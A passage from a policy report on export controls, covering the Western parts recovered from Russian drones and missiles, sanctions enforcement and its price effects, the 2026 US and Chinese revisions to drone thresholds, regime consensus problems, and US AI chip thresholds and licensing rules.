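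The Oreshnik, a much larger missile that Russia first used in November 2024, has a very different guidance system. *What is Oreshnik Made Of?* (2026), by the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO, traces about 470 parts from the missile's instrument compartment to 25 Russian and Belarusian companies. The missile steers by a gyroscope-stabilised platform, and the examiners found no satellite receiver. Most of the parts dated from 2014 to 2018, so they show that Russia could build a guidance system from domestic parts then, but not how many it can build now.

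All these samples include only parts that survived the impact. A brand name also doesn't establish where a chip was made or who sold it to Russia, and CAR has confirmed with manufacturers that some parts were counterfeit. Officials' totals are even less reliable. An adviser to the President of Ukraine said that the weapons fired at Kyiv and its region over six months contained 35,000 foreign components. He listed about 6,400 weapons, or five to six parts each, whereas CAR documented nearly 100 parts per Shahed. The total must leave out most of the parts or be counted differently.

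### What the parts do

A Shahed-type drone has the usual satellite receiver, inertial unit and flight controller. GUR's *UAV "GERAN-2" (Shahed-136) Ы-1276* (2024) describes one Geran-2, the Russian version of the Shahed-136, with a Texas Instruments signal processor on the flight controller's navigation board and a chip-sized gyroscope from a company in Shenzhen in the inertial unit.

Some parts come from the hobby market. The Insider's *Inertial navigation sensors essential for drones continue to enter Russia from China* shows a recovered InvenSense MPU-6000, a motion sensor that makers of open-source autopilot boards used for years. heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4* reports that a Russian jet-powered drone carried a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer popular with schools and hobbyists. The drone also had a satellite receiver from the Swiss company u-blox, linked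 to an Analog Devices motion sensor so it could keep estimating its position after losing the satellite signal.

Such an estimate soon drifts with cheap sensors, so Russian engineers worked mainly on keeping the satellite signal. They fitted antennas with several small elements that together can detect a jammer's direction and filter out signals from it. An antenna with 16 elements can resist 15 jammers, according to Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026).

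According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, the antennas on the original Iranian drones had four elements, but Gerans were flying with an eight-element Chinese antenna by January 2025 and a sixteen-element one by March. The missile list covers airborne satellite receivers designed to resist jamming, so these antennas are closer to a controlled item than most of the drone's electronics. But their makers are in Russia itself and in China, which never joined the MTCR, though it has said it would restrict missile exports in line with the regime.

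Ballistic missiles need more precise electronics. Imported chips in the Iskander-M's inertial navigation system convert analogue signals into numbers, process them and store the results. American companies made 78% of the parts that NAKO identified in that system, according to B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*. These chips also have many civil uses, so a control written for gyroscopes or guidance sets would not cover them when a distributor sells them separately.

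### Why the lists missed them

A phone's gyroscope isn't on the missile list because it is far too inaccurate, and an ordinary voltage regulator isn't on it because it isn't designed for a missile. The list's criteria don't include what a builder can do with a hundred such parts and a satellite signal.

CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace particular parts. Manufacturers and governments often replied that the part was not under export controls when it was sold. One European company, whose relay turned up in a North Korean missile in December 2024, said it could do little about this. It makes the relay in bulk without serial numbers, many distributors sell it to customers in many industries, and the company can't see who buys it after the first sale.

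The mass market made such parts cheap and almost impossible to ration. Phone makers ship more than a billion handsets a year, nearly all with a motion sensor. If Russia built 60,000 long-range drones a year with three phone-grade sensors in each, it would need 180,000 sensors, less than 0.02% of what the phone industry buys. A supplier wouldn't notice an order of that size in its total sales.

### Controlling the use instead of the part

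Governments already had catch-all controls for unlisted goods. In the EU, a catch-all can apply to any product that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or missiles to carry them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as a part in military goods exported without authorisation. The American rule on missiles, section 744.3 of the export regulations, covers every item under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction, including the simplest electronics, if it is for certain rockets or drones. Its main country list has 22 countries.

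These rules depend on what the exporter knows. US law treats exporters as knowing that a buyer will use a part in a missile if they are aware of a high probability of it, and deliberately ignoring warning signs is no defence. But an honest distributor may see no warning signs when a wholesaler orders 10,000 voltage regulators.

The government can supply the missing knowledge itself. Under the US regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security may notify a company that it needs a licence for a certain item, buyer or use because the risk of diversion is unacceptable. Exporters call this an is-informed letter. Officials can give notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. The requirement applies at once, without the drafting and publication that a new rule needs, which is useful when the government doesn't want to reveal what it suspects. But it binds only the company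 that receives the notice, which can make it unfair or ineffective, since a competitor may go on selling the same part until the bureau writes to it too or changes the regulations. The US government sent such a letter to the AI company Anthropic in 2026.

Hayes proposes a broader end-use control that would also apply when the exporter has reason to suspect a prohibited use. It would cover listed and unlisted goods and could start with drone parts. He concedes that it would do nothing about parts from countries that don't participate, which he calls a significant and growing problem.

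### A shared list of customs codes

The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan looked at the parts investigators had taken out of Russian weapons and put the matching customs codes on the Common High Priority List. It now has 50 codes in six groups.

| Tier | Goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits, such as processors and memory |
| 2 | Radio and satellite-navigation equipment, and simple electronic parts |
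| 3.A | Other electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts |

Hayes reports that the codes covered more than 90% of the parts in a sample of wreckage from Shaheds, a Kh-69 and North Korean missiles. About 40% of the parts in the Kh-69 and over a quarter of those in the Shaheds were in Tier 1.

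Existing controls and sanctions already restrict these exports to Russia, so the list doesn't create a licence requirement of its own. It shows companies, customs officers and banks which shipments to check most closely. A customs officer can read a code off a declaration, but would need a laboratory to measure a gyroscope's drift. However, one code for processors covers both the chip in a missile's computer and the chip in a washing machine.

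British officials have used the list to pressure exporters, asking them to show that they checked their buyers and warning that they could be prosecuted under the Russia sanctions. An exporter can still defend itself by showing that it had no reasonable grounds for suspicion. For a company that sells small batches of cheap parts, checking a buyer can cost more than the sale is worth.

### Going after the sellers

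CAR's tracing suggests that diversion usually happens after the manufacturer's first sale, among distributors and resellers. Most of these intermediaries have no direct link to the Russian state and are simply after a profit. Hundreds of supply chains for different manufacturers' parts led back to a handful of large distributors, so pressure on a few companies might disrupt many supply chains at once. (Investigators of AI chip smuggling also spend much of their time on resellers.)

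Governments have therefore blacklisted intermediaries and threatened their banks. The threats to banks seem to matter more. According to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a Kyiv School of Economics study (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), India's exports of Tier 3.A goods to Russia were roughly $1 million to $10 million a month in 2023, then reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks that they risked sanctions for handling payments for this trade, and in September the exports fell to $7 million. One case can't prove that the warning caused the fall, but it's hard to think of another reason for such a sudden drop.

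Blacklisting a single company is easier to get round, especially when governments don't act together. The United States sanctioned the Russian component maker Morion in October 2024, and the EU followed in February 2025. CAR found that Morion was still importing parts in 2025 through a company in China that the United States had sanctioned but the EU had not.

### What the controls did to volume and price

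Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so economists add up what other countries report selling to it. By this estimate, Russia's imports of high-priority goods fell by more than half in value and stayed down, even though its arms industry was expanding. China's share rose from about a quarter to about three-quarters. Risinger and colleagues warn that the method misses some trade. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of these goods in 2023, publishes no product-level data, and comparisons with leaked Russian customs records suggest that other countries under-report.

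Integrated circuits were the hardest to replace. Russia bought about $20 million worth a month from the Netherlands in 2021, but $63 million in December, apparently to stockpile them before the invasion. Hong Kong later became the main source, but its sales didn't make up for the lost Dutch ones. Computer-controlled machine tools are the only tier in which Russian imports have grown.

Byrne's Senate testimony is less encouraging. He said that in many cases imports of microelectronics rose sharply after the invasion, and he presented data on companies linked to the maker of the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone. These increases can be consistent with a fall in the national total, because weapons factories need only part of what the country imports and can outbid the makers of Russian lifts and medical equipment. Such a fall may therefore have hurt civil industry more than the missile programme.

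Estimates of the price effect vary widely because they compare different things.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| What Russia pays China for high-priority goods, against what China's other customers pay | About 300% more in 2025 |
| What Russia pays all its suppliers for the same goods, against the world price | Less than 50% more for most of the war |
| Change in China's export prices from 2021 to 2024 | Up 87% for Russia, up 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere |
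| Change in the price of Russian imports after the invasion | Up 12% |

The first two results come from Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the second edition of the same study. They divided the value of each month's trade by the number of items and capped extreme prices. The two results use different benchmarks, so they can both hold even though most of the goods are Chinese. Chinese goods are often cheap by world standards, so a buyer can pay four times the usual Chinese price without paying four times the world price. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that sanctions caused the premium, part of which existed in 2021.

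The 87% figure comes from *From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland study by Korhonen and Simola (2025), as reported in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. For example, the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%, so the average price doubled, according to Fortune (2025). The 12% figure comes from CEPII (2025), a French research centre, and covers Russian imports much more generally.

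These figures are all average prices per unit, so they also rise if Russian buyers switch to better models. Still, all of them show Russia paying more, and most show the largest increases for goods its arms industry needs. *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre, 2026) also finds the largest price increases among strategic products, although new suppliers replaced much of the lost volume.

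Nobody has measured delay as carefully. The little evidence available suggests the delay was short, at least for drones. A Shahed drone that came down in April 2023 contained a Chinese power converter made that January.

### Better and worse substitutes

The controls also changed what Russia puts in its weapons. In the Kh-69 that CAR examined, 29% of the parts made in 2021 were Russian, but 90% of those made in 2023 were. A Ukrainian official said that Iskanders from 2025 had fewer Western parts and more Russian and Belarusian ones than those from 2022, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine uncovers 100000 Western parts inside Russian missiles and drones*. The official called the local chips low-quality but had seen no effect on the missiles' performance.

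The Geran drone's substitute parts were often better than the originals. Russian and Chinese antennas replaced an Iranian one and became much harder to jam. Russian engineers also replaced the Iranian flight controller, which had an eight-layer circuit board, with a four-layer version that had a built-in inertial unit and was probably easier to make. Most of the antenna changes were probably a response to Ukrainian jamming rather than to export controls.

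### China's turn to restrict

China makes most of the world's commercial drones and their parts, and Russia depends on Chinese parts for drones such as the Geran. At various times Russian factories have fitted the Geran with Chinese engines, antennas, modems, cameras and gyroscopes. Western governments can punish Chinese companies for these sales, but they can't block the sales by refusing export licences.

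On 5 August 2026, China used the same position against the United States. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced strict case-by-case review of exports to the United States of drones, key components and related technology on its dual-use control list. Exporters can no longer use simplified licensing for these sales. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, but The Express Tribune's *China to tighten export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US* (2026) lists the decision among several measures against American restrictions on Chinese technology, which suggests that retaliation was at least part of the purpose.

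The measure covers only the parts on China's list, which probably omits the most ordinary chips, and it is not a ban. Because it depends on destination, it has the same weakness as the Western controls on Russia. An American company might still get Chinese motors or sensors through a third country at a higher price. But the ministry can now hold up an American drone maker's order whenever it chooses, and few suppliers elsewhere could replace China's volume quickly.

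### Did the controls fail?

The argument that export controls failed rests on how many weapons Russia can still fire. According to KAS, a German political foundation, Russia carried out about 56,700 air attacks in 2025, 96% of them by long-range drones, compared with 13,300 in 2024. According to RUSI's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* (2022), Jack Watling, one of the researchers behind *Silicon Lifeline*, saw a chance in 2022 to deny Russia the components permanently, so that it could not replace the weapons it had used. That did not happen. Jamestown's *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* attributes this to weak export controls and to thousands of companies, mainly in China and Hong Kong, that help Russia evade them.

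Defenders of the controls count them as a success if they limit Russia's supply, even if some parts still get through. Korhonen and Simola conclude that sanctions have been effective in limiting Russia's access to the goods. A Western official quoted by Charter97 (2025) argued that if a product's price rises by 80%, Russia can buy only a little over half as much. That is correct if the buyer spends a fixed budget entirely on that product, but a drone factory buys many other things too.

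Suppose a drone costs $50,000, of which $5,000 is for imported electronics. If the price of the electronics rises by 80%, the drone costs $54,000, and a fixed budget buys about 7% fewer drones. If the price quadruples, the drone costs $65,000, and the budget buys about 23% fewer. Either reduction would save some lives in Ukrainian cities. But Russia more than quadrupled its air attacks in a single year, so an effect of this size would not be visible in the total number of attacks.

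For cheap drones, the controls probably raised the price of parts without stopping Russia from buying them. Whether that was a success depends on what the controls cost exporters and how many drones Russia would otherwise have built, which nobody has estimated convincingly. The case for controls is stronger for the specialised chips in the Iskander's navigation system, because few companies make good replacements and Russia still relies on American chips after four years of trying to do without them. Drawing on NAKO's analysis of the Iskander, B4Ukraine argues that governments should concentrate on components like these instead of trying to stop all electronics from reaching Russia.

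## How have governments revised the thresholds as civil technology caught up?

As batteries and sensors improve, a fixed threshold starts to cover products that a surveyor can buy online. Changing the threshold can take years and requires Russia's consent in both regimes.

### From proposal to law

The missile regime's list changes in three steps. Technical experts from the member states propose new wording, all 35 members have to agree to it, and each government then amends its own regulations.

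The entry for satellite receivers shows how long a revision can take. It used to cover receivers for global systems such as GPS. Members extended it to regional systems and added China's BeiDou to the examples at an experts' meeting in Stockholm in May 2017 and a plenary in Dublin that October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) brought the change into US rules on 30 August 2018, ten months after the plenary. BeiDou had served users across much of Asia since 2012, so most of the delay came before the members agreed.

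The same US rule revised seventeen entries, many of them only in wording, such as replacing "above" with "greater than". A few changes were substantive. The members narrowed the jet engine entry to engines that weigh less than 750 kilograms and have a first rotor under a metre across, because larger ones were unlikely to end up in a cruise missile. The bureau expected this to save exporters at most three licence applications a year. The bureau also closed a gap in its own list that had left some crop-spraying drones with a range under 300 kilometres outside missile controls.

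Recent changes to the missile list have been smaller still. NTI records only one change in the 2024 update, to a technical note about iron alloys.

### Consensus with Russia as a member

Russia held the chair of the missile regime when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to SIPRI, it belongs to all of the four main export control regimes except the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons. The other members can't easily remove it. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains that Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and that expelling Russia would need a unanimous vote, including Russia's own.

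Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still agree on some changes to its control list. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers and cameras. Members also deleted entries for certain temperature sensors and underwater lights, which they no longer thought had military significance. But Russia has vetoed several additions, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. Even without a veto, adding a technology to the list can take up to three years.

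In 2024 several governments, including France, Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway, responded by putting the blocked controls into national law, mostly for quantum computers and advanced chips. That September the United States created a licence exception covering 24 technologies for countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries, nine of them in Europe, qualified for at least some of the technologies. The exception rewards governments for copying the American controls, but they cannot veto additions to them.

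The EU had an extra reason to act together. Goods move freely inside its single market, so an exporter can send an item from a member state that controls it to one that doesn't, then ship it out of the EU from there. EU law lets the Commission update the common list in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. In a 2024 White Paper, described in Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, the Commission suggested using this power for items that a few regime members had blocked. That stretches the law's wording, because a blocked proposal is hardly a regime commitment. The Commission still went ahead, and the EU list of November 2025 includes items that EU states had endorsed but the regimes could not agree on, according to *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* from the University of Liège's European Studies Unit.

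Controls adopted this way take effect sooner but bind fewer suppliers. India, for example, is a member of Wassenaar but not one of the eleven countries. Smaller companies also have to track conflicting national rules, as the American Chamber of Commerce in the EU complained.

### The drone that could fly for an hour

A government that wants to relax a control depends less on its partners, because the regimes leave most licensing decisions to each state. The United States relaxed its controls on civil drones in this way in 2026.

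The old American entry, 9A012, covered non-military drones designed to fly beyond the operator's unaided sight if they could stay up for an hour. It also covered those that could stay up for only 30 minutes if they were designed to take off and fly steadily in gusts of 25 knots, about 46 kilometres per hour. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and Britain.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make it easier to export American drones. The resulting interim rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, kept the thresholds but relaxed the licensing. The department said its controls "have not kept pace with the advancement of the commercial UAV market". Exporters could now send drones that flew for less than an hour to most Wassenaar states without a licence, because there was "broad foreign availability" of similar models.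 The rule also let exporters send some drones covered by missile controls to close allies by notifying the government instead of waiting for an individual licence, as long as the drone couldn't carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

The bureau expected these changes to reduce licence applications by 30 a year. That is a small number, though it excludes sales that companies never attempted because of the paperwork.

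In its final rule of 13 August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) dropped the gust test and raised the threshold for national security controls to three hours. According to *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026), the Bureau reasoned that the existing controls were ineffective because drones at the old thresholds were "readily available on the global commercial market". This is a good reason to abandon the old thresholds, but it doesn't explain why the new one is three hours rather than two or five.

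The final rule came 14 months after the president's order, about as long as the satellite receiver change took to get from Stockholm into American law. The need for consensus can't be the only cause of delay, since the United States needed no other country's agreement for the drone rule.

An American company selling a two-hour civil drone still needs a licence in several cases, according to the law firms WSGR and Steptoe:

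- The drone is going to Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or the sanctioned regions of Ukraine.
- The sale involves a military buyer or military use in China, Burma, Cambodia, Iraq, Nicaragua or Venezuela.
- The drone can fly 300 kilometres, whatever it carries, or has a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres. Sales to close allies can often use the notification procedure instead.
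- The drone contains a listed gyroscope, accelerometer, thermal camera, laser or radar.

The range test matters most for fast drones. A drone flying faster than 100 kilometres per hour covers 300 kilometres in under three hours, so it can reach the missile threshold before the endurance threshold.

The condition about sensors comes from the same worry as the QRS-11 dispute. Officials feared that adversaries would buy "inexpensive, low-endurance drones" and remove the expensive equipment. The government eventually relaxed controls on the QRS-11 chip inside airliners, but a single listed gyroscope in a civil drone still brings back the licence requirement for nearly every country.

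The final rule also tightened some controls. WSGR points out that drones once too limited for the entry now fall under it if they can fly beyond the operator's sight. These drones rarely need a licence, but the restrictions on military buyers now apply to them. The bureau also said exporters should check whether a drone belongs under a stricter military entry if its maker added even one minor feature for a military customer that civil buyers wouldn't get.

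### China's Announcement No. 49

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published its own revision on 19 October, jointly with the customs administration and the military's equipment department, and it took effect on 18 November. China belongs to neither regime, but its main drone entry has the same number as the American one, 9A012, and includes the 25-knot gust test that the United States had just dropped. China miscopied one figure in the entry for high-altitude engines, which converts 50,000 feet to 15,420 metres, whereas the American list correctly gives 15,240.

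The announcement requires a full licence for drones that can fly for three hours or more. Drones that can fly for at least 30 minutes but less than three hours, and that meet the gust test, are also controlled, but the exporter only has to register details such as the quantity and end user before each shipment. The table compares the rules for a civil drone that can fly beyond the operator's sight, has a range under 300 kilometres and carries no listed sensor or spraying system.

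| Endurance | US before January 2026 | US, January to August 2026 | US since August 2026 | China since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | Not in the entry | Not in the entry | No licence for most sales | Not in the entry |
| 30 minutes to 1 hour, passes gust test | Licence for all but three countries | No licence for most Wassenaar states | No licence for most sales | Registration |
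| 1 to 3 hours | Licence for all but three countries | Licence for all but three countries | No licence for most sales | Registration if it passes the gust test |
| 3 hours or more | Licence for all but three countries | Licence for all but three countries | Licence for all but three countries | Full licence |

A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that some once-advanced products are now mass consumer goods, and that the changes reflected industry feedback. Wang Yanan, who edits a Beijing aerospace magazine, gave a similar explanation in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), citing farming and power-line inspection. The spokesperson didn't mention the American rule, but the two governments settled on the same three-hour threshold within ten weeks of each other, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

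The ministry had also imposed strict case-by-case review on drone exports to the United States in August. The new announcement neither mentions nor repeals that measure, so American buyers may not benefit from the simpler procedure.

The Chinese list is much stricter on autopilots than the missile regime's. Exporters need a licence for any autopilot specially designed for unmanned aircraft, with no threshold for range or accuracy. This clearly covers the cheap circuit board for a mapping drone, which was hard to classify under the missile list. The board needs a full licence when it is sold alone, but a drone that flies for two hours with the same board inside apparently needs only registration. The difference is odd but has some logic, since someone who buys an autopilot alone could put it in anything.

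China controls drone software just as strictly. Entry 9D901 covers software specially designed to develop, produce or use any drone in the main entries, and the simplified procedure doesn't apply to it. A Chinese company can therefore register and ship a drone that flies for two hours, but needs a licence to sell the customer its specially designed planning software separately. The United States, by contrast, relaxed its controls on hardware and software together.

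The entry for know-how, 9E901, is broader still. It includes flight control for single drones and swarms, inertial navigation, jam-resistant satellite navigation, and navigation by matching terrain against stored data. None of these has a performance threshold.

Another entry, 9E904, consists almost entirely of thresholds. It covers technology that lets people and machines jointly control unmanned platforms on difficult terrain with poor communications. The technology must meet all five conditions:

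- It compresses the meaning of images by at least 75%.
- It reconstructs a single image within 150 milliseconds.
- It correctly interprets at least 70% of task sequences on the device itself.
- It responds to natural language within one second.
- It completes at least 95% of its tasks in unfamiliar environments.

A laboratory can easily time a response, but the success rate depends on which tasks and environments the tester chooses, and the announcement doesn't specify a test. The same system might complete 96% of its tasks on an easy course and 80% on a hard one.

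The announcement includes a useful check on products designed to fall just short of a threshold. If an item's figures come close to the threshold, the exporter has to declare them to customs and mark the item as uncontrolled. Officers can hold the shipment while they investigate any doubts.

### Reinterpreting the missile regime

The Category I thresholds, a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres, have not changed since 1987. American officials based them on the threat they wanted to prevent, according to a history quoted in a CSIS essay on the regime. An expert at a nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. Officials set the range by the size of the Korean peninsula, the most compact region where such missiles seemed likely to spread.

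These thresholds are based on the weight of a warhead and the size of Korea, which better batteries don't change, so they haven't gone out of date as the one-hour line did. But they also cover large reconnaissance drones, which many armies now want to buy. The United States could not get the other members to agree to a separate test for slower drones, so in 2020 it reinterpreted the rules on its own to treat Category I drones that fly below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. This removed the strong presumption of denial. The change also helped makers of airships and drone helicopters, because these aircraft can meet the payload and range thresholds but don't much resemble cruise missiles.

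In January 2025, President Biden issued a directive allowing more flexible review of missile and drone exports to certain partners. That September, the second Trump administration decided to review certain drones as if they were fighter aircraft, which relaxed the review of drones further but did not change the review of missiles.

CSIS regards these changes as repairs, but far too small. It argues that American refusals to export drones didn't reduce the supply, because Turkey, South Korea, Israel and China developed their own industries and took the customers. Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktars when Russia invaded in 2022. Chinese drones come without the conditions that the United States places on how buyers use its own.

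The argument is persuasive about lost sales but less so about their cause. Israel, for instance, was supplying drones to the US Navy before the regime existed. CSIS also concedes that the 2020 change achieved little, because the State Department offices that wrote the detailed guidance added delays and conditions.

The case against reinterpretation is that the regime depends on its members reading the guidelines in roughly the same way. If the United States can decide alone that a large drone counts as an aircraft, Russia can reinterpret the guidelines to suit something it wants to sell, and American diplomats will have a harder time objecting. Speed is also a poor guide to danger. The Shahed carries far too little to be in Category I, but it can do a great deal of damage while flying at less than 200 kilometres per hour. The reinterpretations probably made the rules fit the drone market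 better but made it harder to hold other members to them.

### Who should move the line?

Negotiated changes have the advantage of applying to every member. Existing controls also stay in place until all members agree to remove them, which keeps useful entries along with obsolete ones.

A government could instead make a threshold move automatically, for example by setting the endurance threshold each year at twice the flight time of the best-selling civil drone. This would work for a control meant to cover only equipment better than what anyone can buy, and it might suit AI chips, whose performance improves much faster than drones' endurance. It would be a mistake for a threshold based on danger, because the payload threshold would rise as cargo drones became able to carry heavier loads, even though the warheads it was meant to keep them from carrying had not changed. Manufacturers could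 also influence the threshold through the models they chose to sell.

Expiry dates force officials to justify a control again. The US regulations have a temporary class for newly controlled items, where a control normally lapses after a year unless the bureau extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. This can work for a single government, but in a regime that decides by consensus, any member could end a control by refusing to renew it. Russia, which can now only block the tightening of entries, could then remove them.

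Regulators use a foreign-availability test to determine whether a control still keeps an item from anyone. The formal American version requires a source outside the United States that can supply goods of comparable quality in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. Applying the test properly takes evidence about particular products and sellers. In the January drone rule, the bureau asserted broad availability without naming any foreign drone or manufacturer.

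The test is also partly circular when two large suppliers relax their controls at about the same time. American officials justified their change by pointing to what was for sale on a world market that Chinese companies dominate. The American and Chinese governments have now both made it easier to export drones that fly for up to three hours, so each can cite the other's sales as a reason to raise the threshold again.

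## How are AI chips and computing power controlled, and with what effect?

Thresholds for AI chips become outdated even faster than those for drones, and the United States has revised its chip rules repeatedly since October 2022. The first rules rated each chip separately, while the newest rule also counts the total computing power that a data centre supplies to certain customers.

### What the chip entries measure

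Entry 3A090 on the Commerce Department's list covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security created both entries in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and revised them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2023 rule says that China uses supercomputers to improve the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that close ties between China's armed forces and its companies make civil buyers hard to identify. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips. The bureau accepted that some do, but replied that designing the most advanced weapons takes advanced chips.

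The main threshold uses total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform each second. The formula doubles it because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately.

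Nvidia's H100, which AI companies bought in huge numbers from 2023, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, as chip makers count them. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the H100 is half as fast on them. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs in the top tier, 3A090.a, and the H100 has more than three times that.

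The 2022 version of the entry also multiplied speed by bit length, but it didn't define an "operation", and companies asked how to count them. Regulators had had problems with such measures before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an older measure that gave machines built from cheap, widely sold processors the same rating as specialised supercomputers.

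One complaint about entry 4A090 was that it would require a licence for a civil computer with a single listed chip, much as the see-through rule had required one for airliners with a QRS-11. The Bureau of Industry and Security denied that this was a see-through rule, arguing that the chip changes what the computer can do and the computer then has its own classification. The seller needs a licence either way. But the entry applies only to general-purpose computers, so it normally doesn't cover a DNA sequencer with a listed chip.

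### Chips built to fit the rules

To be on the list in 2022, a chip had to meet the 4,800 threshold and have a link to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company kept the chip's processing speed, reduced its link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

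The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in October 2023 by dropping the link condition and adding a threshold for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials credited the density threshold with covering the A800 and H800. But both chips have a TPP above 4,800, so dropping the link condition was enough to cover them.

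The density threshold matters more for smaller chips. According to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, officials wanted to stop buyers from getting around the controls by ordering more of them. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is in the top tier if its density is at least 5.92.

If Nvidia divided the H100 into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main threshold, but all four would still need licences because their density would still be about 19. If Nvidia divided it into ten, each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and fall outside the entry. The customer would have to connect ten times as many chips, which costs money and slows training.

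A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as less powerful but still able to train large AI systems. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 is in this tier if its density is at least 1.6. At a TPP of 2,400, a chip would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to fall below that density, but standard equipment can print a single piece of only about 860 square millimetres. A designer using one piece of silicon therefore has to keep the TPP under 2,400 to avoid this tier. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

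| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed, GB per second | Memory speed, GB per second | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2,000 | Licence since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | About 2,000 | No licence until October 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence since 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence until April 2025 |
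| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had faster memory than the H100. When a model answers a question, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new piece of text, so memory often limits its speed. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, found the H20 about 20% faster than the banned H100 at this work. The institute wanted the government to block the H20 at once, partly because developers increasingly improve models by having them generate large amounts of text.

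In April 2025 the government sent Nvidia an is-informed letter that required a licence for the H20, but it let sales resume a few months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were needed to get China to restart its exports of rare earths and magnets, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. By his account, the government eased the control for reasons largely unrelated to what the chip could do.

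### From country caps to case-by-case review

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to control chips by total quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to regulate the spread of "large clusters" as well as the most advanced models. The rule required a licence for top-tier chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies.

The rule capped most other countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Each buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, outside the cap. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in place. In August 2026 the regulations, as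 reproduced by CustomsMobile, still included instructions for the calculations applicants must make for a country with a cap.

The next big change loosened the controls on China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials review some chips for China case by case instead of presuming denial. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

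- Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers receive of the same product.
- Chinese orders must not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer screens anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

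The new policy came with a 25% tariff. Chips made abroad must enter the United States before they can qualify, and are subject to the tariff on entry. Baker McKenzie (2026) connects the tariff to President Trump's announcement that the government would take 25% of the revenue.

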